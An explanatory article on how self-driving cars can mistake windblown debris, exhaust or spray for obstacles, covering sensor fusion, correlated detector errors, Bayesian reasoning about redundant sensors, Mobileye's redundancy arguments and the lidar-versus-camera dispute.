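# When a self-driving car takes windblown debris for a pedestrian: perception errors and planning under doubt

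## How a self-driving car builds its picture of the road

A self-driving car steers and brakes according to a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that its software keeps rebuilding from sensor data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the typical world model as a list of objects, one for each road user or other movable thing around the car. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, works from that list. If the list contains a pedestrian 50 m ahead, the car will brake even if no pedestrian is there.

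Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) with another car 20 m, or one second, behind it. The wind blows a sheet of plastic into the lane 50 m ahead, and for a moment the sheet stands upright, about a metre wide and as tall as an adult. The car will reach it in 2.5 seconds. Driving through the sheet would probably do no harm, but braking hard might, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Whether the car brakes depends on how its software describes the sheet, and the software builds that description in several steps.

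### What the sensors measure

Cameras are passive sensors, which record whatever light reaches them. Lidar and radar are active sensors, which emit energy and measure the response (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, 2023). A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. An echo from the plastic sheet at 50 m comes back after about a third of a microsecond. Each echo becomes one point in a cloud, with three coordinates and the intensity of the return (*Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling*, 2025). Many self-driving cars also have radar, which measures relative speed from the shift in frequency of its echoes.

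The sensors complement each other. According to *Lost and Found* (2016), a paper on detecting small objects in the road, cameras offer very fine spatial resolution at low cost, while lidar and radar measure distance accurately but at low resolution. *Perception Simplex* (2022), a paper on avoiding collisions when obstacle detection fails, gives a horizontal step of 0.136° between beams for the main lidar in the open dataset of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. At 50 m, neighbouring beams land about 12 cm apart, so a sheet one metre wide that faces the car catches roughly eight columns of points. With the 1° step of the other lidar in the same paper, the spacing is 87 cm and the sheet catches one column or two. No lidar can detect a thin sheet turned edge-on, parallel to its beams. A sheet tumbling in the wind will therefore grow, shrink and disappear in the point cloud.

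Neither sensor measures mass or stiffness, or whether a thing is alive, so the software has to infer these properties. A plastic sheet and a plywood board of the same size and colour can produce nearly the same points and pixels. *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2020) addresses this problem for a robot that must drive through vegetation. Its basic measure of risk gives every obstacle infinite mass, which would stop the robot at the first clump of tall grass. The paper therefore replaces the infinite mass with a probability distribution. Grass very likely has a mass near zero, with some chance that it conceals a rock, while a tree always has a high mass.

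The plastic sheet is more like the grass. It's probably harmless, but it could be wrapped around a board. A car also can't ignore all debris. *Lost and Found* cites a figure, reported in 2004, of 25,000 US crashes a year due to road debris.

### From measurements to a labelled object

A detector, usually a neural network, searches the data for objects and gives each one a position, a label and a confidence score, for instance "pedestrian, 0.8". Hoss and colleagues point out that rules can only partly define a pedestrian, so engineers specify the concept with a training set of examples instead. This works well for people who resemble those in the set, but it leaves open what the network will do with an object unlike anything in its training data. An upright sheet of about human height, drifting across a lane, may share more features with the pedestrians in the set than with anything else the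 detector has a label for.

Most self-driving cars combine several sensors into one estimate, a process known as sensor fusion, and engineers can do this at different stages.

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. For example, the software can project each lidar point into the camera image and give it the colour of the pixel where it lands. To do this, it must know very precisely how the sensors are positioned and angled relative to each other. An error of half a degree moves a point by 44 cm at 50 m, which is nearly half the width of the sheet. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025), a paper on combining radar with cameras, lists sensitivity to such errors among the weaknesses of early fusion.

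Mid-level fusion combines features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network learns to compute from raw data to help distinguish objects. BEVFusion, one design that *MLF-4DRCNet* discusses, places camera and lidar features on a shared overhead map of the scene, then detects objects on that map.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished detections. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) describes this approach as highly reliable, because it still works when only one sensor does, but also as the coarsest fusion method and often the worst-performing. One reason, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), is that late fusion can't exploit lower-level correlations between the camera and lidar data and relies heavily on the accuracy of each detector. Researchers have lately paid more attention to fusing at earlier stages.

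For the plastic sheet, the choice between late and mid-level fusion affects how much disagreement between the sensors remains visible. In late fusion, the camera's detector might output "pedestrian, 0.8" and the lidar's detector "unknown object, 0.5", and later software can compare the two. A mid-level network typically produces one label with one score, which may not reflect how poorly the point cloud matched a human body. Late fusion can still fail because both detectors can make the same mistake, and may well make it for the same reason.

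### From the label to the brakes

A single detection gives an object's position but not its motion. A tracker estimates speed and direction by linking detections of what appears to be the same object over time into a record called a track. Suppose the wind carries the sheet sideways at 1.5 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. In a tenth of a second, a common interval between lidar sweeps, the sheet moves 15 cm, hardly more than the 12 cm between neighbouring beams, so two sweeps give a poor estimate of its speed. The tracker needs several sweeps, and in half a second the car covers 10 of the 50 m.

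Labels can change along a track too. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports a test of roadside lidar without cameras. After discarding three false positives, the researchers had 48 tracks, and the software labelled 47 of them correctly for most of their duration. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whose outline from the front was about as narrow as a pedestrian's. The classifier also switched labels while its estimate of an object's size was still growing. The paper suggests giving the classifier more memory, so that it uses the most probable label over the whole track. That would help with a cyclist who later turns and shows the bicycle's length, but not with a sheet that resembled a person from the first sweep. The classifier might even keep the wrong label after the sheet had folded up.

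The planner needs an estimate of where each object will be when the car arrives, and that estimate depends heavily on the object's label. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m, about the width of a lane, in the 2.5 seconds available and may also stop or turn back, while a traffic cone will stay where it is. Plastic sheeting fits neither pattern because it moves with the wind. The label also affects the safety margin, since there are good reasons to pass a person more slowly and with more room than a cone. Once the planner has chosen a path and a speed, the control system turns them into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

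In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed ordinary street objects beside a simulated road, in positions that official guidelines allow, and had Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, drive past them. Apollo sometimes labelled trash bins as pedestrians or bicycles, and the simulated car would wait for a bin it had labelled as a pedestrian. The errors persisted across multiple frames. Because the camera images and lidar points looked normal, the researchers attributed the errors to the perception software. In a smaller test of perception alone, Autoware, another open-source system, labelled a mailbox and a pine tree as pedestrians in some positions.

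In one contrary result, Apollo ignored a trash bag, which is probably the closest object in the experiment to a sheet of plastic. Sun and colleagues also used simulated sensors and an older version of Apollo (7.0), so their results are a poor guide to how often a real car makes such errors. The results do show that the label alone can change what the car does, even when the object is in plain view.

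### Kinds of doubt and kinds of error

Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a world model into three kinds. Existence uncertainty is doubt about whether an object is there, classification uncertainty is doubt about what it is, and state uncertainty is doubt about where it is and how it moves. With the plastic sheet, the software may correctly detect an object in the lane and locate it to within a few centimetres. It could justifiably assign the object an existence probability of 0.99. The error is entirely in the classification, so a planner that checks only whether objects exist would miss it.

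A false detection is an object in the world model that either isn't in the road or isn't worth avoiding. A miss is a real obstacle missing from the world model. A misclassification is a real object with the wrong label.

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a false detection and a miss on one shuttle service. The false detection happened in winter, when steam from a heating system rose beside the route. The cameras and the lidar worked correctly and both registered the steam, but the shuttle treated it as an obstacle and waited for it to go away. The miss involved a work-zone cone that had fallen over in front of the shuttle. The system detected the cone and braked, but the cone then seems to have been in a blind spot, and the shuttle moved off again and crushed it.

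An exhaust plume, like steam, is not a solid body, so if the world model puts an obstacle there, no label for that obstacle could be correct. A reflection is an even clearer case, because the place where the object should be is empty. The plastic sheet, however, is a solid object in the place the model records, so replacing "pedestrian" with "plastic sheet" would make the entry true.

These categories can overlap. Someone who cares only about whether braking was necessary could reasonably group the sheet with the plume, as something not worth avoiding. Hoss and colleagues describe a similar overlap between errors about whether an object exists and errors about its state. To score a detector, researchers match its output to the real objects, often with a fixed limit on distance, such as the 2 m that one benchmark uses. If the software places a real pedestrian 1.9 m from the true position,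 the benchmark counts a correct detection with a position error, but at 2.1 m it counts one false detection and one miss. It is still useful to distinguish the sheet from the plume because they need different remedies. Better filtering of airborne matter can remove a plume from the world model, but it shouldn't remove a sheet of plastic, since the same filter might remove a board.

### Who is watching the road

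The consequences of a wrong entry in the car's picture of the road depend partly on whether a person supervises the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, says driver assistance systems are designed to help with certain tasks, such as staying in the lane or keeping a safe distance. The driver remains responsible and can override the system. In driverless operation nobody in the car has that role, and Pandharipande and colleagues warn that perception errors may then propagate into the driving controls. Test fleets often run software meant for driverless use with a trained employee at the wheel.

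Driver supervision probably helps less with phantom braking, when the car brakes though no obstacle in the road warrants it, than with a missed obstacle. A driver who sees the car approach a real obstacle without slowing may have a few seconds to step in. When the car brakes hard without warning, much of the harm can happen before the driver realizes what is going on.

### How well documented the event is

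No published crash investigation seems to describe a car braking for windblown debris that its software has labelled a pedestrian, but a case could lie unnoticed among the 915 collision reports involving autonomous vehicles that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had received by January 9, 2026. California also requires companies to report how often their test cars leave autonomous mode. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined those reports for 2022 and 2023 and found distinct descriptions of what happened in only 4% of them, so cars could have braked for debris many times without the reports mentioning it.

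The evidence therefore has to come from similar events. Jalopnik's *Self-Driving Cars Still Have A Lot To Learn* reports that the causes of unwanted braking in California's test records include small objects in the road and "incorrectly perceived rain". BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, which retells a TechCrunch investigation, reports that test drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist. These false detections are related to, but not the same as, giving a real object the wrong label. The best-known fatal crash, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, involved the opposite danger, because the car responded too little to a real pedestrian.

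A collision in Denver in August 2026 looks closer to the example from the outside. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports that an empty Waymo stopped in a travel lane with no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk. The driver of the van behind it stopped in time, but the next driver hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. The van's driver says nobody was crossing. Waymo says the car slowed steadily and yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting at the curb and then crossed. Without the recorded sensor data, an outsider can't tell whether the car detected a pedestrian who wasn't there or the van's driver overlooked a real one.

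## Why two sensors can agree on the wrong answer

If the camera and lidar detectors both classify the plastic sheet as a pedestrian, the car has two reports in favour of braking. How much evidence the second report adds depends on how often the two detectors make the same mistake about the same object. Engineers know much less about the rate of these shared errors than about each detector's individual error rate.

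### What a second report is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the upright, person-sized things that appear in the lane on some road is a pedestrian and the rest are windblown debris. The odds of pedestrian to debris are then 1:9 before any detector output is considered. Suppose also that each detector outputs "pedestrian" for 90% of pedestrians and for 10% of such debris.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a pedestrian after a report:

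P(pedestrian | report) = P(report | pedestrian) × P(pedestrian) / P(report)

The same formula holds for debris. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(report) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | pedestrian) / P(report | debris)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When one detector outputs "pedestrian", the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

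With two detectors, the likelihood ratio is how often both output "pedestrian" for a pedestrian, divided by how often both do so for debris. If their errors are independent, these probabilities are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The ratio is 81, which raises the odds to 9:1 and the probability to 90%. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021), a paper on combining an ordinary camera with a thermal one, derives its fusion rule this way. The rule is provably optimal if the two measurements are independent once the object's true label is fixed. It can also produce high confidence from modest scores, as in this example, where either detector alone gives only 50%.

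Now suppose the outline of the sheet causes both errors, and the second detector always gives the same output as the first, for pedestrians as well as debris. Both then output "pedestrian" for 90% of pedestrians and 10% of debris. The likelihood ratio is 9, as it was with one detector, and the probability stays at 50%. Software that assumes independence would still compute 90%, so it would be wrong about half of such objects instead of the one in ten that its estimate implies.

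If the detectors' errors partly overlap, the probability of a pedestrian falls in between. If both mistake the same 5% of debris for pedestrians, while their correct reports on pedestrians remain independent, the likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.05 = 16.2. The odds are then 1.8:1, and the probability of a pedestrian is about 64%.

Each detector's error rates are the same in all three cases, so testing the detectors separately can't show whether confidence in the fused answer should be 90%, 64% or 50%.

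### Five frames of the same sheet

The same double counting can happen with a single sensor over time. Suppose each frame gives only weak evidence for a pedestrian, with a likelihood ratio of 2. A tracker that treats five frames as independent multiplies the ratios to get 32, which turns odds of 1:9 into 32:9, or about 78%. If the five frames repeat one mistake, they provide no more evidence than one frame, and the probability should be 18%.

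The true figure probably lies between these. A tumbling sheet changes shape every few frames, but the same network interprets each frame, with the same gaps in its training. As a rule of thumb for counting test data, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that frames are probably highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and largely uncorrelated after 10 m. At 20 m/s and ten frames a second, the car moves 8 m between the first and fifth frames, so even by this rule they are not fully independent evidence.

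A tracker can discount repeated frames. If it takes the square root of each likelihood ratio, for example, five frames bring the probability to 39% instead of 78%. But a discount chosen to suit a tumbling sheet may make the car slow to recognize a real pedestrian.

### When the right answer is not on the list

The calculation so far included debris as a possibility, but a detector may have no label that fits a plastic sheet. A typical classifier gives its labels scores that add up to 100%, even when none of them fits well.

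Suppose one pedestrian in 100 presents a shape like the sheet's, as do one traffic cone in 1,000 and one plastic sheet in ten. A program that knows only pedestrians and cones, and considers them equally likely beforehand, will compute a 91% probability of a pedestrian (0.01/0.011). If plastic sheets are added as a third, equally likely option, the probability drops to 9% (0.01/0.111). The shape fits a pedestrian equally poorly in both calculations, but the first gives a high probability because the program divides by a total that leaves out the best explanation.

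Engineers can add a label such as "unknown object", or have the network score each label separately so that all the scores can be low. Either change helps only if the network learns in training to label things like the sheet as unknown or give them low scores. Researchers can measure the network's calibration, which is whether detections scored 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

Two detectors can also agree because they share a short list of labels. If "pedestrian" is the only label that fits something tall, narrow and moving, the camera's and the lidar's detectors may both output it, even if their networks are quite different.

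### Settling a disagreement

If the camera's detector outputs "pedestrian, 0.8" and the lidar's outputs "unknown object, 0.5" for the same object, one common way to merge the two is to keep the more confident detection and drop the other. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* compares this method with its own. The world model then contains a pedestrian with a score of 0.8 and no record of the lidar's different result.

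The camera and lidar confidence scores may not be comparable. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that lidar detectors generally give lower scores than camera detectors. Keeping the higher score would therefore favour the camera even where the lidar was more accurate.

Always trusting the same sensor isn't much better. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same recorded scenes. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector and 14.3% only by the lidar detector. Of the trucks, 2.9% were found only by the camera detector and 24.2% only by the lidar detector. Always relying on the lidar would therefore work well for trucks but poorly for cones.

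A more flexible method is to learn how much weight to give each sensor. Cao and colleagues gave existing fusion networks a map of each sensor's past reliability by distance, direction and density of lidar points, which raised a standard detection score by up to 1.3 points. Lou and colleagues ran each detector several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the results varied. False detections generally varied more than correct ones, though by one measure the reverse was true for lidar in bad weather. Another network used these measurements to weight the sensors, and detection improved by up to 10.67% in extreme weather. Lou and colleagues designed their method for adverse conditions that the training data covers, so it isn't guaranteed to work on an object unlike anything in that data.

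Some fusion software uses Dempster's rule, which can make an answer certain even when the sources conflict. Each source divides one unit of belief, called mass, among the possible answers. It may also give mass to a group of answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", when it can't distinguish between them. The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, discards the products of incompatible answers, and scales up the rest so they add up to 1.

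Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who introduced fuzzy logic, used an example of two doctors to show how Dempster's rule for combining evidence can fail. One doctor gives meningitis 99% and a brain tumour 1%. The other gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the remainder up to 1, so the combined diagnosis is a tumour with 100% certainty. Similarly, if a car's camera detector gave 99% to "pedestrian" and 1% to "cyclist", and its lidar detector gave 99% to "traffic cone" and 1% to "cyclist", the fused result would be 100% for "cyclist".

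If each doctor was right to exclude the other's diagnosis completely, only the tumour is left, and Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities gives the same answer. But a sensor can rarely exclude anything completely, and a small change to those zero probabilities greatly changes the result. If each doctor moves 0.1% from the favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, the tumour falls from 100% to about 5%, and meningitis and concussion get just under 48% each. The software can also pass the discarded 0.9999 to the planner as a warning that the sensors conflict.

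### Hazards that cameras and lidar share

A large part of the case for carrying several kinds of sensor is that they should make different mistakes. But cameras and lidar both depend on light, and in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues looked systematically for conditions that degrade both. They used a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if some property were greater, smaller or absent. Five experts listed 136 lidar hazards and linked each to a known hazard for stereo cameras. For example, a very dark object has no visible texture in the image and may return no laser light. If an object is highly transparent, the lidar measures whatever is behind it.

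The researchers then looked for such cases in A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi. Software flagged the camera image as degraded in 3,455 of about 41,000 frames, and people inspected the matching lidar point clouds. How often the lidar data also had problems depended strongly on the cause. Of 2,690 frames with real overexposure, usually from a bright sky, only 228 (8%) also had lidar problems, four of them severe. Of 623 frames with particles in the air, many of them spray from wet roads, 426 (68%) had lidar problems, 181 of them severe. Of the 94 frames with very dark areas, 55% had lidar problems.

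Zendel and colleagues did not inspect frames with good camera images, so their counts can't show how much more often the lidar fails when the camera fails than when it works. Calculating how correlated the errors are would require that comparison.

In a laboratory test, a lidar was placed about 2.5 m from various objects. For a glass pitcher, 99% of the measured points lay off the expected surface, and the average error was 1.7 m because much of the laser light reached the wall behind. An empty acrylic stand gave a similar result, but the lidar measured the stand accurately once it held a sheet of paper. Clear plastic sheeting might disappear from the point cloud in the same way and also be hard to see in the camera image, so both detectors could miss it.

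If two detectors label an opaque sheet a pedestrian, the cause is different. Both sensors measure the sheet correctly, but the detectors make the same mistake because of the sheet's shape and what their networks have learned. Zendel and colleagues left this kind of hazard out of their check because the A2D2 dataset lacks examples that are unfamiliar in both images and lidar data.

Errors can also become linked inside the car. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. It can break down when software freezes or delays data before fusion, or when an outside disturbance combines with wear or a slight shift in a sensor's position. These combined faults can look like ordinary clutter, and the fusion software may register them as objects.

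### Independence as a shortcut in testing

Independence also matters for safety testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from a rate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving and argues that society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. Showing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or some 30 billion miles.

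The three researchers, all from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose splitting the perception system into three subsystems that rely on different technologies. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the system follows the majority. It is then wrong only if at least two subsystems err at the same time. Let *p* be the highest probability that any one subsystem errs in an hour. If errors were independent, a given pair would err together with probability at most *p*². The paper multiplies this bound by a constant *c* to allow for some dependence. There are three possible pairs, so the bound is 3*cp*² for missed dangers and the same for false alarms, or 6*cp*² in total.

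If *c* is 1, a total error rate of one in a billion requires each subsystem to err no more than once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore estimate that around 100,000 hours of test data are needed instead of a billion. The figure covers needless braking too, because they count a false alarm as dangerous when the car brakes hard at high speed with another car behind it.

They give reasons for the independence premise but no measurements. They write that bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but are unlikely to affect cameras. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but the camera would tend to miss objects while the lidar would tend to detect some that don't exist. These points about weather and sensor physics are sensible, but they don't cover a solid object that all the sensors measure well in clear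 air and that two detectors then mislabel in the same way.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested the premise on simple image tasks. They measured dependence as the correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for networks that always fail together. (In the earlier example, where both detectors err on 5% of debris, it is 0.44.) On handwritten letters, two networks with the same design and training data had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58, while a different design made hardly any difference. On small colour photographs, the correlation was about 0.73 with shared training data and 0.65 without. At a correlation of 0.6, the probability of a pedestrian in the earlier example would be 58%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

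The networks' errors overlapped most where the networks were most certain. The correlation between their errors was 0.99 or higher in the least uncertain eighth of the images, even for networks with separate data and different designs, and about 0.25 in the most uncertain eighth. Some errors in the least uncertain group may come from ambiguous or mislabelled images, which would count as errors for both networks. High confidence from both networks was therefore not evidence that they had reached their answers independently.

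Even a tiny correlation matters when errors are rare. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they fail together with a probability of about *ρp* + *p*², and the first term is much larger than the second when *p* is small enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that with two subsystems, a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction in test data to about a factor of 100. In Mobileye's formula for three subsystems, the same correlation would require each to err at most once in about 60 million hours, instead of once in 77,000.

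It is also hard to prove that the correlation is low enough. By the paper's estimate, this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but also made the individual networks less accurate.

These networks were small, and most pairs received the same images. To imitate different sensors, the researchers also used views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to give the full saving in test data. They say the results don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

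Cao and colleagues used real camera and lidar data from nuScenes, an open dataset of city driving. The camera's detector missed 53.6% of the annotated objects and the lidar's missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21% of objects, but they both missed 31%. Distance explains some of the overlap, since faraway objects are hard for both to detect. But even within 10 m, both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if the misses were independent.

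These miss rates come from one pair of research detectors, and they are too high to show how a commercial car's much rarer errors overlap. The comparison also counts only which real, annotated objects each detector found, so it can't show how often two detectors detect the same nonexistent pedestrian or give the same wrong label to a piece of debris.

### Mobileye's guardian

Mobileye still uses separate subsystems. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. The company plans to combine the two systems in one vehicle. It claims that keeping them separate can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

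Majority voting works for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake. It may give no result when three subsystems must locate the lane, because they can produce three different positions. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, an undated set of slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes Mobileye's solution, Primary-Guardian-Fallback fusion. A primary system produces an answer and a guardian system checks whether it is valid. If the answer passes, the car uses it; otherwise the car uses the answer from a third system, the fallback.

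The final answer can be wrong in three ways. The guardian may accept a wrong answer from the primary, or it may correctly reject one while the fallback is also wrong. It may also reject a correct answer when the fallback is wrong. Each requires two failures, so if every system fails with probability *ε* and the failures are independent, a condition the slides state explicitly, the combined error is on the order of *ε*², as with a majority vote. Suppose the primary labels the plastic sheet a pedestrian. The guardian will catch the error only if it uses something the primary overlooked, such as how thin the sheet is or how it moves. If it also relies on the outline, it will probably approve the label.

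The slides also argue against feeding all the sensors into one large network. In a simplified model, radar and lidar are easy to learn from, the camera is hard, and each sensor is wrong with probability *ε*. Training on each sensor separately and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to about *ε*². A single network learns the easy sensors first, and its error rate then stays at *ε* for a long time. If *ε* is one in a thousand, it stays there for about a thousand times as long as it would take to learn the camera alone. This is probably because a network that is already right on 999 examples in 1,000 has few mistakes left to learn from. The simplified model assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so it can't show that separate training makes them independent.

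Mobileye does not treat failure statistics as sufficient evidence of safety. In November 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a long average time between failures is critical, but that unreasonable risk must also be eliminated.

### The dispute over lidar

The usual argument for using several sensors relies on cases where they fail for different reasons. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* shows a van with pictures of cyclists on its back, which image-recognition software mistook for real cyclists. Lidar would measure a flat panel there, regardless of the picture. Danny Atsmon, whose company Cognata found the case while building driving simulators, pointed out that the other sensors have weaknesses too, since lidar cannot sense glass and radar senses mainly metal.

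Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar. Fortune (2025) reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" at a conference in August 2025. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company's mileage has shown that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale.

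Tesla relies on cameras. In August 2025, after Uber's chief executive spoke in favour of combining cameras, radar and lidar, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the additional sensors reduce safety and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. But after that change, owners complained of phantom braking in cars without radar. A year after Musk's reply, TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, believes the company is proving the experts wrong and that cameras alone can make self-driving safe, comfortable and affordable.

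Musk's question has an answer in the earlier example. If the camera's detector outputs "pedestrian" and the lidar's outputs "debris", and their errors are independent, the two likelihood ratios are 9 and 1/9. They cancel, so the probability of a pedestrian returns to the original 10%, compared with 50% for the camera alone. Even if both detectors err together on 5% of debris, the disagreement lowers the probability to 17%. The car doesn't have to choose one sensor over the other, because it can use the disagreement as evidence. If Tesla removes the lidar, the camera still makes the mistake and the car loses a chance to detect it.

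Still, a second sensor can make a car less safe if the software combines the reports badly. A rule that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle will add the radar's false alarms to the camera's. Software that wrongly assumes the sensors' errors are independent can also be more overconfident with two sensors than with one, as when it computes a probability of 90% and the right figure is 50%. That danger arises when the sensors agree, a case Musk's objection doesn't cover.

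Musk has not always rejected additional sensors in principle. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) published a private message from 2021 in which he wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said at the time that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes. Electrek does acknowledge that badly fused data from several sensors adds noise.

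The companies' public statements don't establish how much lidar contributes. Waymo's record is evidence that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can operate without a driver, but its software, maps and choice of routes also contribute to that record. To isolate the effect of lidar, someone would have to run comparable software on the same roads with and without it. Tesla's decision to drop radar is closer to such a comparison, but it involved an older, low-resolution radar and provides little evidence about lidar.

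The plastic sheet is a harder test for lidar than the van. The cyclist pictured on the van is flat, so the lidar points don't match the shape of a real one. With an upright sheet, the lidar would detect a real object standing in the lane, and its detector would have only about eight columns of points to tell the sheet from a person by small differences in depth and outline.

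## Experiments on false detections from airborne matter

Exhaust, spray, dust and snow can all make a self-driving car detect an obstacle in a clear lane. Researchers have studied these false detections far more than those caused by windblown plastic, partly because they can produce exhaust plumes and spray on demand. Most of the basic experiments date from before 2025, and newer work has focused on filters and larger datasets.

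### How a lidar detects a cloud

A laser pulse widens as it travels and may be several centimetres across by the time it reaches a plume of exhaust. Some of the light hits droplets and returns as an echo, while the rest continues to whatever is behind the plume. If the plume is 20 m away and a parked car is 5 m behind it, the plume's echo arrives after 133 nanoseconds and the car's echo 33 nanoseconds later. If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo, a thin plume doesn't appear in the point cloud, but a dense one can appear in place of the car.

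The team behind Skynet, a research car described in *All Weather Perception* (2016), was surprised to find that condensing exhaust could produce large plumes of lidar points. The car's software also tracked snow trailing behind other vehicles as if it were a set of objects.

A few scattered points seldom cause false detections, because detectors respond to compact clusters. But a plume half a metre wide and as tall as an adult can produce a cluster much like a pedestrian's. The two are most alike at a distance, where a person returns too few points to show arms and legs.

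### Exhaust and road spray

For *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022), Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues drove behind other cars in a cold city with a 40-beam lidar on the roof. They labelled the points in 1,380 scans by hand and found about 96,000 exhaust points, or 70 per scan. From the public dataset DENSE, they also labelled 113 scans whose camera images showed exhaust. The exhaust points formed dense clusters that reflected very little light and hung above the ground.

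The researchers then ran a detector trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset recorded in clear weather. The detector reported objects inside some of the plumes. The paper gives examples of these errors but no rate. More varied training data may not prevent them. According to *Robust 3D Object Detection in Cold Weather Conditions* (2022), detectors trained on bad-weather datasets could still produce ghost objects or get the size of real ones wrong, because those datasets contain so little exhaust.

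*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (Walz, Bijelic and colleagues, 2021) measured the rate of false detections in road spray. The researchers fitted a car with a water tank and nozzles and had it overtake a test car and cut in front. The test car carried a stereo camera, a radar and two lidars, and the researchers reviewed the recordings by hand. When the spraying car drove at 70 km/h, the lidar detector's ghost detection rate in the spray reached 100% at distances of 16 to 24 m. At higher speeds the trail of spray grew longer, and the rate was 100% from 20 to 32 m.

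Those figures come from a lidar whose whole housing spins and throws off water. The second lidar produced far fewer false detections only because a film of water had blocked it, and its detector also missed the real car. Judged by false detections alone, the blocked sensor would have looked better. The radar kept detecting the car throughout. For up to four seconds, the camera's view was too poor for safe steering, and its detector mistook the tail lights for distant cars.

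These trials used artificial spray and one lidar detector, so the 100% figure doesn't apply to wet roads in general. But they show that a false detection can persist over many metres of driving, which makes it harder to dismiss as momentary.

Cameras can also mistake airborne matter for objects. Goberville, El-Yabroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of LiDAR and Camera Data in Real-World Weather Conditions*, placed a camera and a simple lidar on a cart and pointed them at a dummy and a walking person, at most 15 feet (4.6 m) away. They watched the video to count the camera software's wrong labels. Light snow produced the most errors, and in one image the software labelled a snowflake as a road sign. The software also made more errors than expected in fair weather, probably because the scene didn't look like a road, so snow can't account for all the errors.

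### More snow, better scores

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors on two sets of labelled winter recordings, one with 4,100 frames from Michigan and one with 7,000 from Canada. For cars, the detectors' average precision, a score that rewards finding real objects and penalizes false detections, rose rather than fell as the snowfall grew heavier.

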